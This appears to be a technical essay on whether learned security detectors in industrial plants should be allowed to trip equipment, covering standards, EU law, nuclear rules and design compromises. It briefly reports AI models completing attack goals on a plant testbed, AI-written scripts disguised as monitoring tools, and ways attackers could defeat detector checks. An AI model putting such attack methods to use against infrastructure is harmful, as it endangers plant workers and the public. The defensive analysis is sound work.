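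According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces water boiled off as steam, and the water level fell. The protection system shut the reactor down at 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark, and emergency pumps started at 35 inches below it. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, leaving roughly 90 inches of water over the fuel, before the pumps restored it. The flow from one pump system oscillated until operators took manual control.

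The plant filed that notice on the day of the shutdown, while the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation, and the notice does not mention software. The source for the link to the update is therefore Krebs, who cites a report filed with the regulator.

Unlike the solar trips, this trip was correct, because the water really was low. If Krebs's account is right, the mistake was allowing a monitoring computer to disturb the process in the first place. A plant that installs a learned detector "for alerts only" should check whether the detector's computer can write to a control system, even just to synchronize two databases. If it can, a faulty update can cause it to affect the process in ways nobody approved. A one-way connection that only lets data out of the control system would prevent this.

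### What carries over to learned detectors

Shared errors are at least as likely with learned detectors. If a supplier sells one pre-trained model to fifty plants, all fifty have the same blind spots, and a shared update can introduce a new one everywhere on the same day. Models with different designs can also fail together if they learn from the same data. This may be why four of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues tested misjudged the same later recording, although the shared scoring method may also have contributed.

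Detectors trained separately for each site should make more varied errors than identical inverters do. But sites that use the same software and method of setting thresholds may still react alike to a shared event, such as a voltage dip that disturbs every factory in a district. Staggering updates, so that a few plants run a new version for some weeks before the rest, would limit the damage from a faulty update but would not address an error already present at every plant.

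The cost rule from the solvent tank also needs adjusting, because its cost of acting, c, covered one trip at one plant. When many devices share an error, c has to include the cost of the other trips likely to happen at the same moment. A detector that looks acceptable on its own may then fail the test.

A learned detector's false trips may be harder to correct than the inverters' were. Engineers could trace the inverters' false trips to a readable rule, 57 Hz for 10 milliseconds, change it, and predict what the new rule would do on any recording. Replaying the data would also reproduce a learned detector's false trip, but the detector may have no single number to correct. Retraining it on that case can change its response to others, so engineers have to test the whole model again. They can still put a fixed delay or limit around the detector, and that part would be as easy to inspect and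 correct as the inverter's timer.

Neither the solar trips nor the Hatch shutdown involved a learned detector. One may have tripped a working plant at some other time, but the evidence might not have survived. The cause of about 13 per cent of the lost output that NERC analysed in 2021 remained unknown. Some plants had stored only one reading every five minutes, some inverters had overwritten their fault codes, and some staff did not know that their plant had reduced its output. Investigating a learned detector's trip would require more than those plants kept: the input data, the score, the threshold and the exact version of the model running at the time.

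## What standards, laws and official guidance allow

None of the main documents bans outright a learned security detector that acts on an industrial process, but few of the rules mention one. This leaves even more room for interpretation than in 2016, when inverter manufacturers read a permission to disconnect as a requirement. What a plant may do depends mostly on whether it treats the detector as a security tool or as part of its safety equipment.

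### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice is in the *Principles*, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from six countries. The *Principles* advise operators to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. They do not prohibit such control or specify where the limit should be.

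The agencies distinguish passive from active systems. A passive system makes recommendations, which engineers can put through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. An active system directly influences control, and CISA warns that its problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in.

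This advice suits the gentler action in the solvent tank example, where the detector limits the feed valve to half open and a person checks the tank. It is harder to apply when the process safety time is too short for a person to respond. The agencies don't discuss that case directly, but they tell operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to AI. For the tank, that would mean relying on the level switch and the SIS for the fast response.

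The agencies' strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. The agencies say only that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. A small classifier that scores valve positions falls under this milder warning.

CISA also wants operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. This calculation showed that only one in 585 of the tank detector's alarms was real. But the guidance doesn't set an acceptable ratio, so a plant could get that result and still connect the detector to the valve.

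Operators should also have a way to revert from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the change. If the detector blocks traffic, the plant can simply switch the blocking off. Reverting is harder if the detector replaces sensor readings, because the conventional controller needs the sensor that the detector has just rejected. A backup sensor would solve this. The agencies also expect staff who rely heavily on AI to lose some of their manual skills, which makes manual control a weaker fallback.

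The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. NSA (2025), which announced the guidance, lists this among the key mitigations. The recommendation conflicts with giving a detector any authority to act, because a detector that can close a valve needs a path back to the valve. A plant can follow it fully only if the detector just raises alerts.

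Other passages are more permissive. The agencies expect that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. They also list autonomous defence of OT and IT among the functions of systems on the business network. Neither passage sets conditions for letting such a system trip equipment.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duty. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. All the named companies except BP sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in what it recommends. However, its advice on active control does little to promote those products, and is consistent with NIST's rule against security measures that impair safety and MITRE's advice to keep automatic prevention away from real-time control traffic.

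### What a safety integrity level measures

To count as safety equipment, a detector must meet much stricter standards. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. IEC 61511 adapts it for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

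| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

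The tank's detector caught 90 per cent of attacks, so it just misses SIL 1, which requires fewer than one failure in ten. Even a better detector's level would be hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets SIL 1, it would have to catch about 30 test attacks in a row. SIL 2 would take about 300 and SIL 3 about 3,000. The test attacks would also have to resemble future ones, and a capable attacker will look for the kind that the detector misses.

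IEC 61508 uses these probabilities mainly for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. It treats software errors as systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers control them through specification, review and testing, with more demanding methods at higher safety integrity levels. A learned model's mistakes are also systematic, but the usual methods assume that someone can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and the individual weights in a neural network have no such requirements.

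The chance of failing when needed also leaves out false trips. A detector that closed the feed valve every minute would score very well on this measure because it would never miss an attack. Where a false trip is dangerous, engineers have to assess it as a separate failure. If the tank detector, with its 53 false trips a year, could instead stop the coolant pump of a vessel with a heat-releasing reaction, it would cause about 0.006 dangerous failures an hour, or 600 times the limit for SIL 1.

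A plant can avoid most of these requirements by leaving the detector outside the SIS. Under IEC 61511, however, it can claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective function in the ordinary control system. A detector there could still be useful, but the plant could not use it to justify a much weaker SIS.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not forbid AI, although people sometimes claim it does. Its software part has a table that rates design techniques for each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table makes no recommendation for or against "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses a technique rated "not recommended" has to justify the choice and agree it with the safety assessor, which is a high barrier in practice.

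Dynamic reconfiguration, which means changing a system's arrangement while it runs, has the same ratings. A SIL 2 safety function that moved its program to another controller after an attack would therefore face this objection even if a conventional algorithm chose the destination.

Both entries predate modern deep learning, and the AI entry concerns correcting faults. It fits a learned estimate that replaces a failed sensor fairly well but a classifier that triggers a trip less well, and developers and assessors can reasonably disagree about whether the entry applies to such a classifier. Work on a third edition of the standard was under way by 2024.

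### Where a detector fits in TR 5469

The gap in IEC 61508 led to a separate document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The certification company Nemko explains that the technical report offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements.

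One of the two ways TR 5469 classifies AI is by technology class, which describes how far engineers can assure the safety of a technique. Engineers can develop and review Class I techniques using existing functional safety standards. Class II techniques need additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III techniques.

The usage level describes what the AI does:

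| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automatic decisions | A learned model orders the SIS to close its valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A learned diagnostic reports a failing SIS sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system | Software proposes trip rules for engineers to check |
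| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A detector closes the ordinary feed valve beside an independent SIS |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A detector receives data over a one-way link and raises alerts |

The examples are illustrations, and a real classification would depend on the plant. The solvent tank's detector probably belongs at level C as long as the SIS can keep the tank safe on its own. The detector still affects how often the SIS has to act, because the SIS must stop every attack the detector misses.

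The level can change without any change to the detector. If the plant's operator later decides that a cheaper SIS is enough because the detector also guards against overflow, the tank's safety then depends on the detector's decisions, which puts the detector at level A1. Engineers should therefore check the classification whenever they change the safety case or update the model.

The technology class depends on the model and the evidence available. MinMax stores two limits for each sensor, which an engineer can read and compare with the plant's hazards, so it could plausibly be Class I. A neural network might be Class II if its task is narrow and its data cover the conditions in which it will operate. A network trained on steady operation and expected to recognise unknown attacks during a shutdown seems much closer to Class III.

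The successor series, TS 22440, is meant for developers of safety-related systems that include AI. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three areas as TR 5469 and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The series was still in development during 2026. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April. Until the series is complete, developers have the older standards, which barely cover learning, and TR 5469, which describes the problem but sets no requirements.

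### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One such group is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A detector at a waterworks or power station may be high-risk for this reason. A detector on a solvent tank at a chemical works would not fall into this group, even if the solvent is very dangerous, but it could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product such as pressure equipment.

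Recital 55 of the EU AI Act states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but are not operative rules. The exclusion makes sense for a detector that shows alarms to a security team, but it is much less clear that it makes sense for one that can open a breaker.

The EU changed the relevant definition in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component can now qualify if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the second condition can include systems that at first seem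 unrelated to safety.

The amendment also excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control where these are unrelated to safety, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety. It contains no similar exclusion for cybersecurity, so that exclusion still depends on the recital.

### Which side a security detector falls on

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies, is the best available indication of how regulators may separate high-risk systems from others. It places outside the high-risk group a cybersecurity monitor for energy networks that watches network traffic, alerts security staff, and operates independently of the OT systems that directly control the grid. Unlike that monitor, a detector with authority to trip equipment does more than alert staff and is connected to control systems.

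A system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage is outside the group, partly because it cannot act by itself and a wrong warning does not cause an outage. Patrol robots in a heating plant are also outside it because they can detect problems but not intervene. The Commission includes an AI system that works as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. A learned estimate that replaces a suspect pressure reading in such a network would do much the same job.

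The examples are not entirely consistent, however. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not when it enriches a grid operator's decisions. Presumably the classification depends on how critical the decision is and how much the operator relies on the software, but the examples give no test for either.

I think a detector that can trip equipment is better read as a safety component. Operators usually trip a generator during an attack to prevent physical damage or injury, which is a safety purpose even if the danger began on a network. A false trip could also endanger people, so the detector may qualify because of what happens when it fails. Either way, its purpose is hard to describe as "solely" cybersecurity.

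The vendor has a reasonable counterargument, because Recital 55 does not distinguish between alerts and automatic action, and a firewall that blocks an intruder is a normal cybersecurity product. This argument is fairly strong for a detector that blocks unfamiliar computers at the edge of a plant, but it weakens as the action gets closer to the process. Isolating a PLC can leave a valve without supervision. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, the protective roles in the Commission's draft include controlling or supervising a system that performs a safety function. Authority to isolate or override the SIS would probably count as such a role.

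The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the law amending the AI Act, explains that the provider determines a system's intended purpose when deciding whether it has a safety function. A vendor could therefore sell a detector for alerts only, and a plant could later connect its alarm output to a breaker. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original vendor normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but the amended article removes that duty if the vendor clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A plant that makes the connection itself may then have to prove that the model is safe without being able to inspect its training.

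This interpretation is not settled. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, before the EU adopted the new definition on 8 July. The general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

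### What high-risk status would require

Under the Act, a high-risk system can act automatically, without a person approving every trip. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, and make it accurate, robust and secure. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively and stop it when necessary. For a relay that acts in milliseconds, oversight could mean setting its limits beforehand, reviewing its decisions and being able to disconnect it.

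The system must also record events automatically, and its user must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Such records would have helped in investigating the solar disturbances of 2021, because some inverters had overwritten their fault codes before anyone investigated.

These duties do not apply yet. In the Future of Life Institute's text, they start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a detector installed in 2026 could remain outside them for years. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a detector on new plant data counts as a significant change in design.

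### Self-evolving safety components in machines

A learned detector can also be part of a machine. For example, it might stop a robot whose position readings look false. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will govern new machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, the older Machinery Directive still applies.

The new regulation includes software in its definition of safety components. It also has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can't certify these components without a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system.

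The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a safety function during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year.

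These limits would seriously constrain a detector that refits its estimate of normal operation every hour, as Shi and colleagues tried, because refitting could gradually change when a machine stops. The manufacturer would have to show that no permitted update could make the stop function unsafe, perhaps by setting fixed bounds on the threshold.

It is less clear whether the category includes a frozen model, meaning a neural network that never changes after training. Its behaviour comes from machine learning, but the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that it falls outside the category. Excluding frozen models would be odd from a safety standpoint, since they can also fail on unfamiliar data, although they are easier to test because every copy behaves as the tested one did.

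The need for a notified body also affects whether AI is high-risk under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is both a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. A self-evolving safety component in a machine can meet both conditions.

Through the Digital Omnibus, the EU changed the requirements that come with that status. It removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and told the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to avoid two overlapping sets of technical rules. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

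| EU rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| New definition of a safety component | 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving components | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Additional AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

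### Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada

The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery in nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators have their own, older rules for protection systems, the systems that shut down a reactor or start its emergency cooling. These rules are strict about independence and evidence, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

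In September 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains principles for developers and operators, not licensing requirements. The regulators want developers to apply established safety and security engineering to AI, and to consider how serious a failure could be and how independently the system acts. A detector that can trip a reactor without human approval would rank high on both.

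The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI includes a scale of autonomy. At level 1, AI helps a person make a decision, and at level 2 it plays a larger part, but the person still decides. At level 3, the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without human intervention. A detector that only raises alarms would be at level 1 or 2, and one that acts unless an operator overrules it would be at level 3. The NRC expects to scrutinize more autonomous systems more closely.

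US nuclear rules would make a trip controlled by a learned detector difficult to license. Protection systems must be separate enough from control systems that a control failure cannot disable them. They must also go to a safe state, or one shown to be acceptable, if they lose power or encounter harsh conditions. Under IEEE 603, which the NRC has incorporated into its rules, a protective action must run to completion once it starts, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. A detector that started emergency cooling and then stopped it when its anomaly score fell would break that rule.

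Britain relies more on the operator's safety case. For important computer-based safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects evidence that the developers followed high standards, plus checks that are independent of the developers' work. A learned model could in principle meet both expectations, but good test scores from the team that trained it would provide only part of the evidence.

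Canadian design requirements call for two separate, independent and diverse means of shutting down a reactor. Two learned detectors might not be diverse enough to qualify, because they can easily make the same errors. Adding a learned detector to two conventional systems would avoid this problem, but the detector could still cause false trips.

None of the three regulators appears to have approved a learned model to decide when to trip a power reactor. Their rules for protection systems don't remove the risk from detectors elsewhere in the plant. A security detector with authority to isolate a feedwater controller could cause a shutdown like the one at Hatch without being connected to the protection system. The detector's authority therefore needs review even when the plant classifies the controller as ordinary equipment.

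## Whether a learned detector should hold this authority

The rules leave so much open that a plant's owner largely decides how much a learned detector may do. Few people have publicly debated how much it should be allowed to do. Security companies call for faster automatic defence, and plant specialists warn about AI in control loops, but most of them are discussing broader topics than a detector that can close a valve.

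### Attacks that outrun an operator

Speed is the main argument for giving a learned detector this authority. Booz Allen, a US consulting and defence contractor, had AI models attack an isolated testbed that resembled a manufacturing plant, with real controllers and hundreds of other devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models met all eight attack goals. One run took just over 16 minutes from the first breach of the outer network to action in the zone that holds the controllers.

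Human approval can take longer than the attack. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research the company did for one of its products, in which a traditional security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval. The automated attacker had taken over the whole domain, the group of computers and accounts managed together on a network, in six minutes.

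Suppose an attacker reaches the solvent tank's PLC 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter and holds the feed valve fully open. The tank overflows eight minutes later, at minute 24, so an approval that arrives at minute 45 is 21 minutes too late. Booz Allen wants defence to run at machine speed and, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), calls for a "binding readiness clock" for critical infrastructure. CyberScoop points out that the company sells AI security tools, but adds that the main conclusions agree with other findings.

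These figures support acting quickly on the network more than they support tripping the process quickly, because the tank fills at the same rate however fast the attacker moves. If an alarm sounded at the moment of the breach, a ten-minute check by a person would finish six minutes before the attacker reached the PLC. An automatic trip matters most when the first alarm comes after the valve is already open.

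*Cyber-Physical Protection Platforms Safeguard Critical Operations* (Cantrell, 2021) makes a fuller case for physical action. The article promotes SIBERprotect, a Siemens product in which detection systems report each threat and its priority to a dedicated PLC. For a high-priority threat, the PLC quarantines the affected production cell and puts its equipment into a state engineers chose beforehand, "not necessarily 'off'". At a water-treatment plant, for example, it could hold a chemical pump at its last acceptable dose.

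Cantrell says the quarantine starts less than a second after detection, but many learned detectors need a minute of data first. Cantrell mentions AI-driven detection but does not specify whether a learned alarm or a fixed signature would trigger the response. The article's main figure, a cut in recovery work from 2,000 hours to eight after a 2017 ransomware attack, was estimated afterwards, not measured in a test.

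### Cheaper attacks, and more of them

AI may also make attacks on plants more common. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from August, describes attackers who search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers and use AI to write scripts to attack them. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The targets include the F-series, which runs safety functions. The agencies think the attackers are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing to cause disruption.

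Other evidence suggests the same trend. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten AI models produced complete attack plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. The tests did not involve attacks on a running plant. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says it is now practical for an attacker to study equipment found at only one site, because doing so takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (large language model).

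More frequent attacks would strengthen the case for giving a detector authority, because a larger share of its alarms would be real. The tank detector, with its 53 false trips a year, failed the cost test badly at one attack a decade. It would pass at about three attacks a year if all of them reached the feed valve. But a plant with that many intrusions should secure its network before it lets a detector control its valves.

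The agencies' advice is consistent with that. They tell owners to take PLCs off the internet, install patches, tighten access and monitor for unusual commands. Their mitigations include intrusion detection that alerts staff, but not automatic action against a controller.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, a Washington-based industry association, goes further in favour of AI. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration on baseline security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions. The report is weak support for giving a detector authority. Companies that sell AI-enabled defences would benefit from the recommendations on them, and the term covers far more than automatic trips, since it would include software that only helps an analyst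 sort alerts.

Many practitioners reply that most attacks don't need a sophisticated response. Benny Czarny, who runs the security vendor OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that "the answer is not simply better AI detection" and urged owners to remove the attacker's path to critical systems (*ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). Recent attacks on hundreds of US water systems support this view. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems.

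Prevention also fails. *The Prevention Bias Problem*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an oil and gas site where a "temporary" firewall rule had let all traffic through for months. Dragos wants response plans that "execute immediately after threat detection", though people as well as software can execute a plan. It also estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks have any monitoring. If that is roughly right, most plants have no detector to give authority to.

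### When the defence causes the outage

The most practical objection is that a false trip can cause the outage an attacker wanted. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, that some old systems can't be isolated from the network "without creating serious operational problems". *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, by the security company Insane Cyber, makes a similar point about AI advice, which may be sensible on an office network and dangerous in a plant.

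An attacker can deliberately trigger the alarm. The people who gain from a quick response may also not be the ones harmed by a mistaken one. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that when Le and Stadler's learned agent resets a healthy tank process, "the plant absorbs the outage".

Cantrell answers that the system should choose a better action than shutdown. In one of the article's examples, a detector finds two of a beverage plant's five filling lines compromised, and the system stops and quarantines those two while the other three keep running. A false alarm would then stop two-fifths of production instead of all of it. This is a good reply where equipment divides into independent lines, but a much weaker one for a reactor that depends on its coolant pump.

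Failing to act on an attack can also cause an outage, and a long one may be hard to survive. According to the IT Nerd article, the OT Cyber Coalition cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Both sides can use that figure, since organisations that can't sustain manual operation would suffer more from either a successful attack or a prolonged mistaken isolation.

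### Failures nobody can list in advance

Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, is one of the best-known practitioners urging caution. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that companies are moving AI into the control loop under pressure from boards and investors. He wants AI to undergo the same testing, validation and continuous assessment as control systems, and plants to remain able to run without it. He also argues that autonomous decisions make it harder to find the root cause of an incident. Dragos sells the monitoring he recommends. Lee is writing about industrial AI in general, but his argument applies directly to a detector that can trip equipment.

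Testing a learned detector measures its errors only under the conditions tested, so a good score may mean little once the plant's normal readings shift, as they did on SWaT. Engineers can list the ways a level switch fails and work out what each failure would do to the tank, but they can't make such a list for a neural network.

A supporter of giving detectors this authority can reply that engineers don't have to bound the model's errors if they bound its actions. Suppose the tank's detector can only limit the feed valve to half open, at a cost of $1,500 each time, and a separate timer allows this at most once a week. The detector can then cost the plant at most about $78,000 a year, however poorly the model performs. If overflows cost $1 million each and happen once a decade, preventing 90 per cent of them saves an average of $90,000 a year, so even the worst case would be tolerable.

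That is a strong reply, but the cap has drawbacks. The detector's ordinary false alarms would use up many of the weekly actions, and an attacker could provoke one alarm and attack the next day. The calculation also holds only if the action costs about $1,500 in every state of the plant. The cost of a coolant trip has no such limit, because one trip at the wrong moment could destroy the vessel.

### Another device to attack

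An intruder can use the detector's own path to the equipment. SIBERprotect is an example of the shared weaknesses that Jamieson and colleagues warned about. Its response PLC is a Siemens S7-1500, a series that the August advisory lists among the targets. The listing doesn't mean that anyone has attacked SIBERprotect, and a well-protected PLC is much safer than one exposed to the internet. But a plant that installs it has another controller to patch and defend, and that controller's commands can stop production.

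A detector that learns to allow monitoring software may also allow a script disguised as that software, but a stricter detector may block the real software and leave staff unable to monitor the plant.

The best answer to this objection is to keep the detector's powers small. If the detector's only output is a single wire that can limit the feed valve to half open, an intruder who controls the detector can do only that. Engineers can also send data to the detector over a one-way link, so that an intruder cannot use it as a route into the network. An intruder could still silence the detector, but the plant would then be as safe as it was without one, unless its owner had weakened other protections because of it.

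### Reversible actions only

A common compromise is to let the detector take only actions that staff can undo. This works for a firewall rule that blocks an unfamiliar laptop, because removing the rule restores the connection within seconds.

But reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. Cantrell suggests that a detector could halt both production and shipping at a pharmaceutical plant after an unexpected change to a controller's program. Staff could resume shipping the next day at little cost, but a half-finished batch might have to be scrapped. Likewise, if a pump runs dry two minutes after the solvent tank's feed valve closes, reopening the valve a minute later won't repair the pump.

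A better test of reversibility would therefore include time. If someone needs five minutes to notice and undo an isolation, it counts as reversible only while the process can safely go five minutes without supervision. With this test, the design prevents most lasting harm from a single false alarm, but not the harm from repeated ones. An attacker could provoke a two-minute block every three minutes, each harmless on its own. The design also rules out some drastic actions that a runaway reaction may need.

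### A fixed rule that must agree

Another design lets the detector act only when a simple, readable rule also indicates danger. For the tank, the rule could be that a separately wired gauge shows the level above 75 per cent.

An attacker who holds the feed valve open raises the tank level from 60 to 75 per cent in three minutes. By then the detector has raised its alarm, so the valve starts to close at once and finishes 20 seconds later, with the tank about 77 per cent full. If the level is above 75 per cent during only 2 per cent of false alarms, false trips fall from 53 a year to about one, within the limit of 1.7.

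On its own, 75 per cent would be a poor trip limit, because the level may pass it harmlessly many times a year. The detector's alarm gives a reason to act on a level that would normally need no response. This benefit depends on the detector and the level rule being wrong at different times. If start-ups both disturb the detector and raise the level, so that a fifth of false alarms coincide with a high level, the tank still has more than ten false trips a year.

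The rule also prevents the detector from acting on any attack that doesn't trigger the rule. A rule that triggers on a high tank level won't trigger when someone empties the tank. If the gauge shares a network with the PLC, an attacker can stop the detector from acting by freezing the gauge's reading at 60 per cent. Harder cases are attacks that keep every measurement within its normal range, such as slowly spoiling a product or wearing out a valve with constant small movements. A learned detector is most useful against these attacks, but under this design it can only advise on them.

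A person can also provide the second check. CyberScoop describes an example from the December 2025 guidance in which staff compare a model's warning about a compressor's temperature with readings on the plant floor before acting. This can catch problems that no written rule covers, but only if the process is slow enough for someone to check the readings in time.

Contact with a decoy, such as a fake PLC, is usually much better evidence of an attack than an anomaly score, because nobody has a legitimate reason to give it commands. Booz Allen reports that in its tests, defenders triggered containment within seconds of an automated attacker engaging a decoy. An inventory scan could still contact one by accident, and an attacker who goes straight to the real PLC won't trigger the decoy.

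### Permitted actions for each plant state

A mistaken action is often dangerous only at certain times, so engineers can list what the detector may do in each state of the plant. The list resembles the action masks in Wilson and colleagues' ship simulator, except that it depends on the physical process. For the solvent tank, it might look like this:

| State of the tank | Permitted action | Reason |
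|---|---|---|
| Steady production, level above 50 per cent | Limit or close the feed valve | The pump has at least ten minutes of liquid |
| Start-up | Limit the feed valve to half open | Closing it could run the pump dry in two minutes |
| SIS has tripped | Alert only | Operators need their view and controls |
| State unknown | Alert only | No action is known to be safe |

This removes the false closure during start-up, which was among the worst entries in the tank's hazard analysis. It also forces engineers to consider each action before an emergency. Cantrell's example of a water-treatment pump shows why this helps. If the pump keeps injecting chemical at a fixed rate and the flow of water halves, the concentration doubles, so "hold the last acceptable dose" is safe only while the flow is steady.

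Cantrell also suggests that a network breach at a prison or embassy could trigger physical measures to stop people leaving. Those measures could kill people during a fire. The list would have to make a fire alarm override the detector, and someone would have to think of that case beforehand.

Unlisted states remain a hazard. So do false state signals, because an attacker who can make a steady plant appear to be starting up can reduce the detector's authority. The list also grows quickly. Ten actions in six states make 60 entries to check, and five product recipes could raise that to 300. Engineers would have to review the entries whenever the process changed.

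### A veto with a deadline

A time-limited veto deals with the slow approvals in Booz Allen's research, because the action goes ahead if nobody answers. The longest possible veto is the process safety time minus the time taken by detection and the action:

| Process | Time before harm | Detection and action | Longest veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with full-load field and no load | 12 seconds | At least 60 seconds | None |
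| Solvent tank, already 80 per cent full | 240 seconds | 110 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Solvent tank at its normal level | 480 seconds | 110 seconds | 370 seconds |
| Full Tennessee Eastman process, false temperature | About 20 minutes | 110 seconds (assumed) | About 18 minutes |
| Simplified reactor, pressure reading 10 per cent low | At least 10 hours | Nearly 4 hours | About 6 hours |

The veto works well for the simplified reactor but is useless for Khan and Madnick's generator, where the detector itself is too slow. For the tank, just over six minutes may be enough for an operator who is at the screen and knows the process, but two minutes probably isn't. An attacker who first raises the level slowly can therefore remove most of the operator's chance to object.

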